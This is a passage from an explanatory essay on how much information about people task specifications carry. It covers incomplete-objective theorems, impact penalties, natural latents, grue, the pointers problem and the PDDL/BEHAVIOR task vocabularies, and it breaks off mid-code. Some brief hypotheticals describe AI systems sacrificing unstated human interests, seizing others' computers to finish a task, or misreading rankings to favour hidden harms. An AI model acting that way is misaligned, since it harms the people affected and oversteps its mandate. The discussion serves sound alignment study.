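Their second theorem gives the condition under which that is a disaster. Suppose that for every number *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any *u*, the robot will eventually drive the person's utility down to *u* or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the sets aren't all compact, there is at least one incomplete objective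 that a robot could pursue forever without this happening.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designer does best with 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the robot maximizes it with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

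The theorem does not give the number of bits an objective must contain. A person with only four concerns could write a complete objective in a few lines, so the theorem supports the complexity-of-value argument only if people care about many things. The theorem also assumes a robot that keeps optimizing without limit. The engineer's request mostly sets thresholds, so the machine gains nothing by lowering the liquid's freezing point further once it is below −45 °C. If she had asked for the lowest possible freezing point, the machine might have sacrificed price, smell and anything else she forgot to mention to lower it by one more degree.

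The paper also gives two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the person. Alternatively, the person can check the results regularly and change the objective, which helps as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. With further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*, combining the two leads to the best possible state. Regular checks also let the first request be short, because the person supplies the missing information later, much as Wittgenstein's builder does by calling for one stone at a time.

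### Impact measures and the state of a room

An impact measure penalises a machine for changing the world more than its task requires. It is meant to hold constant the attributes that the task description omits, without listing them. A rule such as "other things being equal, change less" is short and does not mention people, so it is an attractive safety term for a system that should know little about them. Shah considers the rule to contain only a few bits of information. He worries that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the system from ever doing anything, because the system would treat those few bits as all it needed to decide what to do.

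Shah and colleagues compared two impact penalties with their own method, which infers preferences from the state of a room. The first penalizes any change in a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. The second, relative reachability, penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

Their own method works backwards from what the robot first sees. Someone called Alice has been acting in the room, and she usually, though not always, chooses what is best by her own preferences *θ*. For each possible *θ*, the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in the present state $s_0$:

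$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories}} p(\text{history}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

It then chooses the *θ* that makes $s_0$ most probable. An unbroken vase on the way to the door suggests that Alice took care to walk around it, since she would probably have broken it otherwise.

| Situation | Task as stated | Feature penalty | Reachability penalty | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
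| Vase on the way to a door | fails | works | works | works |
| Moving toy train on the way | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples to pick, but no stated task | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Train needs a battery, and the task mentions it | works | partly works | partly works | works |
| Train needs a battery, but the task omits it | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase that Alice never went near | fails | works | works | fails |

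With the feature penalty, the robot breaks the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Both penalties also discourage it from putting in a new battery, since that is a change. Inferring Alice's preferences from the room works better because the robot can see that one battery is gone and the train is still running, which suggests that Alice wanted it to run. This inference fails with the distant vase because none of Alice's sensible routes went near it, so its survival isn't evidence that she cared about it.

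The penalties contain few bits of information about people and cannot distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Inference often can, but only by gathering information about what Alice wants. A short instruction such as "go to the purple door" is enough because Alice has already arranged the room, which is the background *y* here, to suit herself.

The researchers told the robot how everything in these rooms worked. They also wrote the list of features by hand, so they had already decided that broken vases were worth counting. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with learned components. Its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state. That state came from an optimal policy for the skill rather than from a person going about her day, so the experiment is better evidence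 that the method can scale than evidence of how much a real kitchen would reveal.

### Tasks with short rules

Some worthwhile tasks can be specified with very little information about people. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is *N*" is a complete specification once someone fills in *N*, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. A request for a formal proof can also be short, because a program that checks such proofs can be a few hundred lines long. Finding the factors or the proof may take years, but that doesn't make the description longer. Anyone who worries that a powerful system might seize other people's computers to finish sooner will want further safeguards, though some of these could be locks and disconnected cables rather than words in the task.

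The inequality for shared background also limits how much any specification can reveal about its authors. Let *h* be a complete description of their interests and *s* the specification. Putting *h* for *x* and *s* for *y*, and rearranging, gives

$$K(h) - K(h \mid s) \le K(s) + \text{a small term}$$

The left-hand side is how much reading the specification shortens the description of its authors. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same kind of difference to define how much information a model contains about a task. The right-hand side is at most about the length of the specification. So the 4,800-bit coolant request can reveal at most roughly 4,800 bits about the engineer and her colleagues. It probably reveals far fewer, since much of its length is ordinary chemistry and spelling.

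This is good news for anyone building a domain-restricted AI, but the specification's length has to include everything it relies on. The coolant request refers to a catalogue *C*. If the catalogue lists 100,000 chemicals at 100 bits each, it adds 10 million bits, some of which reflect what people have found worth buying. The same applies to a vocabulary with a long definition of "safe". The limit also rises with every new request, so a thousand requests could reveal a thousand times as much as one.

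A few bits can also be very useful to a reader who already knows a lot. An outsider might have an encyclopedia of 1,024 civilisations, including ours. Ten bits would be enough to pick out our entry. If the coolant request supplies those ten bits, perhaps through the temperatures and fire risks it mentions, the outsider can read about our marriages and wars. The request has still revealed only ten bits, because the rest of the information was already in the encyclopedia.

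### Pointing to what a language model knows

Language models are a real example of such an encyclopedia. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how short a program could be and still make a pre-trained model perform well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, slightly shorter than the coolant request, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. A program of 3,992 bits considerably improved another model's English-to-French translation.

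Those few thousand bits point to abilities the model already had from its training data, since they are too few to contain arithmetic or French. The best GSM8K score the researchers could reach from Olmo3-7B with random weights was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent after pre-training. The measured program lengths exclude the model and standard software libraries, and they are only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Some abilities also required much longer programs. One pre-trained model needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, though far shorter programs were enough after further training.

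Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had weakened part of the complexity-of-value argument. He was addressing Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He distinguished three problems: getting a machine to understand human values, writing down a function that judges outcomes as people would, and getting a machine to care about that function. He agreed that MIRI had never thought the first was the main difficulty, but argued that they had expected the second to be hard. He claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and that developers could soon use such a model's answers as the function.

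Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because it made the right thing harder to get into a machine's preferences. In 2024 he added a similar note to the essay about the Outcome Pump. Barnett answered that he had never attributed the first view to MIRI, and that his point was about the second problem.

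One commenter framed the dispute in terms of program length. If values are complex, a machine is unlikely to acquire them by chance, but the program "now call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short. Someone replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its information.

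The phone call does show that a short instruction isn't enough by itself. Its success also depends on what the person or model at the other end knows, and on how well the answers hold up when a powerful system searches for outcomes that will get a "yes". In the same discussion, another commenter suggested asking how complex a goal is given everything the machine already knows about the world, which is $K(x \mid y)$ with the machine's knowledge as *y*. On this measure, Barnett has a good case that language models have made human values much easier to specify, at least to about the standard of ordinary human judgment. He acknowledged that whether a machine would then pursue those values is a different problem.

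Designers who want a chemistry system to know little about people would not want a language model inside it. They could keep the model in a separate building and let the chemistry system send it one molecule at a time, as with the toxicology laboratory. Each yes-or-no answer would give the system at most one bit of information about people, but a search through a million molecules could give it up to a million bits.

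## Whether any observer would form the same concepts

People can use a short word such as "safe" for a complicated set of substances because they share a background. If every observer would acquire the same background just by studying the world, a machine could acquire it without learning much about people in particular. One reason to doubt that every observer would is Watanabe's theorem, cited by Dreyfus, that every pair of objects has the same number of predicates in common.

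### The ugly duckling theorem

People call Watanabe's result the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The proof is short for four objects, such as brine, ammonia, silicone oil and a wooden spoon. It starts by treating every possible grouping of them as a predicate.

1. Each object is either in a grouping or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. One of them is true of everything and one of nothing.
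2. A predicate that is true of both brine and ammonia can still go either way on silicone oil and either way on the spoon, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.
3. Those four are {brine, ammonia}, {brine, ammonia, oil}, {brine, ammonia, spoon} and the grouping that contains everything.
4. Step 2 works for any pair, so brine and the spoon also share exactly four predicates.

The same argument works for any number of objects, so counting shared predicates can't explain why brine seems more like ammonia than like a spoon.

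Even if only a few basic features should count, someone has to choose them, and the choice can reverse the result. In this table, "matched" is an invented word for things that are either both liquid and poisonous or neither.

| | Liquid | Poisonous | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | yes | no | no |
| Ethylene glycol | yes | yes | yes |
| Table salt | no | no | yes |
| Arsenic | no | yes | no |

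If the basic features are "liquid" and "poisonous", water agrees with salt on one feature and with arsenic on none. If "poisonous" is replaced by "matched", meaning "both liquid and poisonous, or neither", water agrees with arsenic on one feature and with salt on none. "Matched" looks artificial because its definition uses the other two words. But someone who grew up with "matched" could define "poisonous" the same way, as "both liquid and matched, or neither".

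An observer therefore needs some preference among features. Evolution could supply part of it, since an animal that did not group tigers together would be more likely to be killed by one. Many species would share that preference, so it would reveal more about tigers' prey in general than about humans in particular.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in predictions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date.

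Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which terms need a date depends on which terms you start with. Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (which swaps green and blue) would need a date to define "green".

A machine that learns "safe" from examples faces the same difficulty, because it could learn a concept that matches "safe" for every substance in its training data but differs for a new one.

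Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions. If he was right, which words are suited to prediction depends partly on the history of a language, and an observer with a different history might make different predictions after seeing the same emeralds. That would support the origin claim, though an outsider would learn more from the history of "green" about how people have talked than about what they want.

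### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis gave a different answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He accepted that there is a property for every possible grouping of things, but he thought that only a small minority, the perfectly natural properties, account for real resemblance, and that they do so regardless of anyone's interests. The mass and charge of particles are good candidates. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, definitions should start from physics rather than from English or the language of "grue", so the symmetry that Goodman relied on disappears.

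Lewis also used naturalness to settle what words mean. If two interpretations fit people's use of "green" equally well, the one that assigns the more natural property is better, other things being equal.

His measure is a little like description length, with physics as the machine that runs the program. It handles simple cases well but is less helpful for everyday words. A definition of "tree" in terms of mass and charge would be enormous, yet a visitor from another planet would probably soon notice trees. So whether an observer forms a concept must depend on something besides the length of its definition in physics.

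### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world has compact high-level summaries and that many different kinds of mind will learn to use the same ones. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divide it into two claims. The first is that this convergence happens, and the second is that minds converge on the summaries that depend on information repeated in many parts of a system.

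Anyone can estimate how fast a gear is turning by looking at any small patch of it, but they can't learn the velocity of a single atom by looking at a distant patch. Details like the atom's velocity rarely matter to anyone elsewhere. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it doesn't need to know about each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon obscures their effects.

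Under the hypothesis, the set of useful summaries is also roughly discrete. A mind could track any of infinitely many weighted sums of a gear's speed and temperature, but Wentworth expects most minds to track the two separately. Minds need not all have the same concepts at any one time. Someone who has never seen snow lacks a concept of it but could learn it from a few examples.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some evidence that such convergence is common. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they heard it. The paper also cites measured similarities between neural networks. The babies are weak evidence about other kinds of observer, because they share a brain design and needs with the adults who teach them.

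### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two observers, Alice and Bob, who study the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about these parts, but each explains them with latents, which are variables that an observer infers rather than sees. The theorem gives two conditions under which Alice can be certain of calculating her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

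A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the two parts if they are independent of each other given its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Someone who already knows a coin's bias learns nothing about a second batch of flips from the first.

A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly like this, because any small patch of the frame shows it.

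A natural latent meets both conditions. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. It says that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, and therefore natural. When there are no errors, the argument is short:

1. Suppose that Alice's latent is redundant. She can calculate it from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two answers always agree.
2. Bob's latent mediates. Given its value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so Alice's two calculations are independent as well.
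3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if each has a single possible value. So Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's, which means that it determines hers.
4. Conversely, Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since nothing more about $X_1$ remains to be learned from $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she must be able to calculate her latent from either part alone, which is redundancy.

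If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names. Otherwise, Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's does not.

### Temperature and coin flips

Temperature is the paper's standard example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two chunks of gas, some distance apart, in a closed container at equilibrium. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so the temperature is nearly redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, an observer who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of the other. Any observer whose latent explains what the chunks have in common must therefore have information about temperature, even if she has never felt warm or cold.

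The qualifiers "almost" and "nearly" are needed because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits and calculate them for a coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches, but the median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches occasionally favour different sides. Given the second batch, Carol's average uncertainty about the median of the first is 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain mainly when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of the possible biases fall in that range, and for those the uncertainty is about 1 bit.

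The theorem says that a mediator determines a redundant latent with an error of at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{mediation}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who knows only the bias can therefore predict Carol's median with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left. If the conditions fail slightly, the translation is only slightly inexact.

### A failed proof and its replacement

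The bias of the coin is not redundant in this strict sense, because 1,000 flips can't reveal it to six decimal places. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, which requires only that someone who knows one part would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. They call these latents stochastic and the strict ones deterministic. In August 2025 they announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists. A reader of the post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, suggested the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both the mirror and your skin. Neither the fog nor the goose pimples reveal the exact temperature. But if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give you goose pimples, either one shows whether the room is that cold, and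 that yes-or-no fact is the deterministic latent.

The post now opens with a note that one step was invalid and that attempts to repair it failed. The translation theorem is a separate result, so the mistake doesn't affect it. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. It shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most a constant times that of the stochastic one. The constant was 9 in the faulty proof and 1,771 in the new one. Other people soon reduced it to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

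The size of the constant matters for task words. Suppose that the errors of a stochastic latent total 0.01 bits. The errors of the deterministic latent could then total up to 17.7 bits with a constant of 1,771, or about 1 bit with a constant of 96. A yes-or-no word such as "safe" contains at most 1 bit, so even the improved bound guarantees very little about it. A constant of 2 would make the guarantee useful, because it would limit the errors to 0.02 bits.

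Vocabularies also contain words at several levels of generality, which a single latent doesn't capture. *Condensation* introduces a theory by Sam Eisenstat with similar aims to Wentworth's. It allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations, such as one for everything in a laboratory and another for the acids alone. If two observers both organise their latents as efficiently as the theory allows, each concept, together with the more general ones above it, translates exactly into the other's scheme. This ideal case requires every latent to be recoverable from any single observation it helps explain, so real vocabularies will at best come close.

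### Applying the conditions to the coolant

Boiling point is a plausible natural latent over suitably chosen observations. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be thermometer records from two pans of the same unknown liquid, both boiling at sea level. Either record gives the boiling point to within a small error. Once the boiling point is known, the remaining fluctuations in one record don't help predict those in the other. People chose the Celsius scale, but an observer who used a different scale could convert the figures.

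If Alice and Bob instead record everything about two flasks of the liquid, the natural latent becomes something like the identity of the liquid. Knowing the boiling point no longer makes the flasks independent, because they also have the same density, smell and viscosity. The boiling point is still redundant, since either flask reveals it, so by the theorem Bob can calculate it from any latent that explains what the flasks have in common.

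But the same is true of every other way of grouping liquids. Ten liquids have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible groupings, and one flask is enough to show whether its contents belong to any given one. "Freezes below −45 °C", "safe" and "has an English name beginning with B" are all equally redundant. The conditions identify the liquid but don't favour any way of sorting liquids into classes, so Watanabe's problem recurs one level up.

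An observer who knows that a flask contains ethylene glycol therefore has, in one sense, all the information needed to judge whether it is safe. But he may lack the function that turns names of liquids into judgments of safety. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but it could be as long as a toxicology database. Chan and colleagues raise a general form of this objection. Some codes are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key, so a coded message can contain exactly the same information as the original and still be useless to a reader who lacks the key. They argue that a full theory of shared concepts must account for how minds represent information as well as how much of it they have.

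For "safe" to be a natural latent in its own right, the observations have to include whoever the substance might injure. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are medical records from two large groups of people who took in the same dose, and the records show only who fell ill. Both groups give about the same estimate of the risk, and given that risk, one group's results do not help predict the other's. The probability of injury, the $p_x(e)$ of the engineering definition, is then at least a stochastic natural latent. Replacing one group's records with records from rats would work less well. Rats tolerate more ethylene glycol than people do, for example, so the two sets of records would have only a cruder kind of toxicity in common.

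To infer the acceptable level of risk, $\tau$, an observer would need another set of observations, this time of what people decide. Two regulators in the same country might both make rulings that reflect the risk their society tolerates, and the observer could infer that level from either set of rulings. If the regulators were in countries with different standards, there might be no common level to find.

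"Safe" can be a natural latent, but apparently only over data about people. A chemistry system that learned the concept from such data would still be learning about humans, about their bodies from medical records and about their preferences from rulings.

An observer who studied only molecules might never group brine, ammonia and silicone oil together as "coolant". But Chan and colleagues think cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, and the same could be true of what garages keep on their shelves. A visitor who compared garages in Oslo and Toronto would find similar bottles next to similar engines, and she could use one garage to predict what was in the other. She could discover "coolant" this way without wanting to cool anything, though the concept would still depend on the people who stocked the shelves.

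### When there is no guarantee

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent apart from some quantity on which they always agree. For example, two toxicologists might each call half of all new chemicals safe and agree nine times out of ten. Using the first toxicologist's verdict as the latent leaves an error of 0.47 bits, because the second's verdict does not fully reveal it. Using no latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Other choices distribute the error differently, but none removes it. Two panels of 500 toxicologists might do better if their members make independent mistakes, because each panel's majority would be much more predictable from the other's, just as batches of flips are more informative than single flips.

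The observers must also agree on how to divide up what they observe. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always either both to the left or both to the right of a central point. If an observer records the position of each particle, either record shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. She could instead describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass shows which side they are on, but the distance does not. Physicists use both descriptions, and neither is obviously the right one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can find some division that they both accept.

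Human interests can influence how the data are divided. An engineer who divides a chemical company's records by flask could find a natural latent about liquids, since that is the information the records share, while a sales manager who divides the same records by customer could find one about what customers buy.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is just as important. It is reasonable for two observers who have both studied boiling liquids at length. It fails for a domain-restricted AI whose designers have kept it away from data about people, because it will not predict a hospital ward as well as a doctor does, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it shares the doctor's concepts. Similarly, Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an advanced AI, but he suspects it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness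 isn't in the environment. The concept "useful" may be more like "easy to understand" than like "electron".

No theorem shows that a learning system will find a natural latent, even when one exists. Chan and colleagues made this criticism of Wentworth's earlier results in 2023, and also objected that those results mostly concerned infinite distances. The 2025 paper answers the second objection with a theorem that covers finite cases and allows for errors, but it gives only informal reasons to expect that a system would find the latent. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it should suit a system with little room to store or transmit information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input.

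A concept that every observer shares isn't necessarily worth using in a request. Any chemist on any planet might have the concept of boiling point, but that doesn't explain why someone would want a liquid that stays liquid at minus 40 degrees. Suppose there are 1,024 natural latents for describing a flask of liquid, and the coolant template uses four of them. There are about 45 billion ways to choose four, so the choice could reveal up to 35 bits about whoever made it. An outsider could therefore learn something about people from the selection, even if the words themselves contain nothing about them.

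### The pointers problem

A person who wants something must also get the machine to aim at the right concept, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, not on what they see. The engineer wants her mechanics to be healthy, including those she will never meet, so she would not be satisfied with a machine that only kept her from hearing about the sick ones.

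In his own example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves, but the pictures of many worlds with a genocide happen not to show any. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that are not publicized. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, which they often cannot do.

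People may also care about things that don't exist. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to seem happy to him. A machine that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains nothing that corresponds to the ghosts. Wentworth thinks "tree" is a much easier case, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. Natural latents partly solve the problem for such words, though someone still has to work out which latent each word refers to.

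The word "safe" could cause either kind of trouble. Suppose a customer believes that nothing made from plants can be poisonous, and she asks for a safe coolant. The machine could give her a toxic plant extract that she would call safe, or a harmless synthetic fluid. If it has only a concept of toxicity, it will choose the synthetic fluid and may never learn why she returned it.

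## The vocabularies of existing task languages

Engineers who build a task language have to choose a whole vocabulary, whereas philosophers can choose whichever words suit their arguments. Many of these engineers have published their vocabularies, so anyone can count how many of the words are about people.

Several of these languages descend from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues wrote for a planning competition in 1998. Their manual, *PDDL*, gives its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain: which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. PDDL itself supplies little more than brackets and logical words such as "and" and "not". In a template from Linköping University, the line for predicates contains only blanks such as PREDICATE_1_NAME, and the author of each domain fills them in. Someone writing about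 kitchens might begin like this:

```
(:predicates (cooked ?x) (in-oven ?x))
(:action roast
   :parameters (?x)
   :precondition (in-oven ?x)
   :effect (cooked ?x))
```

From this, a planning program can work out that roasting makes a thing cooked and that the thing must be in the oven first. It has no other information about the word "cooked", and would find exactly the same plans if "zib" replaced it throughout. PDDL itself contains no information about people, so any such information has to come from the domains they write in it.

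### A language for housework

BEHAVIOR is a set of household tasks that researchers at Stanford University use to test robots in simulation. The tasks are written in BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language. BDDL looks like PDDL, but StanfordVL's *The BEHAVIOR Dataset of Activity Definitions and BDDL* explains that it has no symbols for actions, so a program can't plan with it directly. A BDDL definition lists objects, the conditions at the start and a goal. The simulator has to check whether the goal holds, so someone has to write a test for every predicate.

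*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, whose 100 activities came from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government asks people how they spend their days. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which was based on a survey of what people wanted robots to do. The survey covered 2,090 activities, filtered from 540 activities in three time-use surveys and more than 180,000 article titles from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, 1,461 respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do an activity for them. Each activity received 50 ratings, and the averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The final 1,000 activities are the 909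 with the highest scores and 91 from the first version.

The origin claim could hardly be clearer here, though the people in question were Americans, about three-quarters of them white. An outsider who studied the activities would learn about uncooked turkeys and outdoor Christmas lights, which not everyone cares about.

The filtering also affected the vocabulary. Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that the simulator or the language couldn't handle. Steaming clothes needs physics that the simulator lacks, sweetening food requires a sense of taste, and a nativity scene needs more exact positions than BDDL can express. They also removed reading a book and everything that involves other people or live animals, such as asking for a raise. As a result, BDDL has no words for persuading, thanking or comforting anyone, and its vocabulary understates how much people care about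 each other.

The nouns also came largely from WikiHow. Workers collected five articles for each activity, a program picked out the noun phrases, and people kept the ones that named tangible objects. They then matched these to WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. Each meaning is called a "synset"; apple.n.01, for example, is the first meaning of "apple" as a noun. The synsets form a hierarchy, so someone writing a grocery task can require five pieces of "edible fruit" instead of two apples and three bananas. BEHAVIOR-1K has 2,964 object categories at the bottom of this hierarchy. WordNet supplied 1,538 of them, and the researchers created the other 1,426, including a container for every substance, such as a flour sack.

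WordNet brings in groupings that English speakers made long before there were household robots. "Edible fruit" includes apples and bananas but excludes deadly nightshade berries, which some birds eat without harm. A correct definition of that category would probably have to specify who eats the fruit.

### How BDDL's properties depend on people

Each kind of object also has properties that determine which predicates can apply to it. An apple can be cooked or sliced, for example, but not switched on. Li and colleagues list 36 properties. They assigned 16 by hand and derived 8 from other properties, so anything foldable also counts as unfoldable. For each of the remaining 12, they wrote a question to ask about every object. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answered 8 of these questions, and crowdworkers answered 4 (the paper's text gives 5, but its table shows 4). The researchers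 used GPT-3 only for questions on which its error rates, measured against people's answers, were below 10 per cent in a trial sample.

The 12 questions divide like this:

| What the question mentions | Properties | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A human | breakable, sliceable | 2 |
| What somebody designed the object to do | openable, toggleable, fire source | 3 |
| Neither | liquid, flammable, heat source, cold source, absorbs liquid, cookable, slicing tool | 7 |

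An object is breakable if a human could break it into pieces by dropping it on the floor, and sliceable if a human with a knife could slice it easily. The label "liquid" only requires that the object be a liquid.

The count depends on how strictly one reads the questions. "Can it be cooked?" mentions nobody, but people do not call a heated boot cooked. A slicing tool must be able to slice an apple, a physical test that happens to use something people eat. Even "source of heat" would literally describe a cow, but the table's examples are an oven and a toaster.

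The question about "breakable" mentions a human as a convenient way to specify a fall of about a metre, but a machine could release the object from that height instead. The reference to people is harder to replace in "openable". Someone with a hammer can open a coconut, but nobody designed it to open, so the question is about a maker's intentions, much as in Thomasson's account of artefacts.

Once the researchers have the answers, the simulator doesn't need the questions. Li and colleagues describe tests for 29 predicates, and all of them are physical:

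- *Sliced:* a slicing tool has pressed on the object with a force of more than 10 newtons.
- *Frozen:* the object's temperature is below 0 °C.
- *Soaked:* the object has absorbed at least 50 particles of a liquid.
- *Open:* a relevant joint has moved more than 5 per cent of the way through its range.
- *Cooked:* at some point the object has reached its cooking temperature, but it has never reached the temperature at which it burns.

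(The figures for slicing, freezing and soaking are defaults that can vary with the object.)

In the first version, the test for "open" counted a window as open if someone had moved it by a crack, which isn't what people usually mean. In the second version, a goal of "not open" means fully closed. The simulator can measure every joint, but a person had to list the relevant ones, because a microwave is open when its door is open, regardless of the position of its buttons.

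Each food must reach a set temperature to count as "cooked", such as 58 °C for squash, 63 °C for crab and 74 °C for a chicken leg. American food-safety authorities also recommend 74 °C for poultry, because it kills the bacteria that make people ill. The simulator's test for a cooked chicken leg doesn't refer to illness or people, so the meaning claim is false of it. But the number 74 still contains a little information about what people can safely eat.

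### One activity line by line

StanfordVL publishes a short definition of cleaning a pool. The version below leaves out the numbers that tell one object from another.

| Line | What it means |
|---|---|
| **Objects** | |
| pool, floor, scrub_brush, shelf, detergent, sink, agent | The things in the task. "Agent" is the robot. |
| **Start** | |
| (ontop pool floor) | The pool stands on the floor, so it is presumably a paddling pool. |
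| (stained pool) | The pool has stains. |
| (ontop scrub_brush floor) | The brush is on the floor. |
| (ontop detergent floor) | So is the detergent. |
| (inroom shelf garage), (inroom floor garage) | The shelf and this floor are in the garage. |
| (inroom sink storage_room) | The sink is in a storage room. |
| (ontop agent floor) | The robot stands on the garage floor. |
| **Goal** | |
| (ontop pool floor) | The pool is still on the floor. |
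| (not (stained pool)) | The stains have gone. |
| (ontop scrub_brush shelf) | The brush is on the shelf. |
| (ontop detergent floor) | The detergent is on the floor. |

Most of these words describe positions, and a machine could test them without knowing anything about people. The goal is more revealing because it requires the brush to be on the shelf but the detergent to be on the floor, so a robot that put the detergent away would fail. The definition doesn't include a reason for this, and a family with a toddler might want the detergent kept off the floor. Srivastava and colleagues wrote two definitions of each activity because people do the same chore in different ways. The goal also has no condition on the sink, so a robot that broke it could still pass.

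"Stained" is the only word here that sounds disapproving. In the second version, an author can instead write that an object is "covered" in a named substance, which the simulator checks by counting particles. A cake with sugar on it and a washing machine with mould in it can both count as covered. The judgment that mould is unwelcome is now expressed in the goals of particular activities rather than in the vocabulary.

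### Games that people invented

People set themselves goals for fun as well as for housework. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a one-player game with a way of keeping score. The researchers contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished. They kept 98 games after discarding those that were duplicates, broke the rules or were unclear.

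They translated every game by hand into a small programming language, which they based on PDDL and extended whenever a participant's game needed something new. A program in this language says how to play and how to score, and it can also say how to prepare the room and when the game ends. Throwing a ball into a bin looks roughly like this:

```
(then
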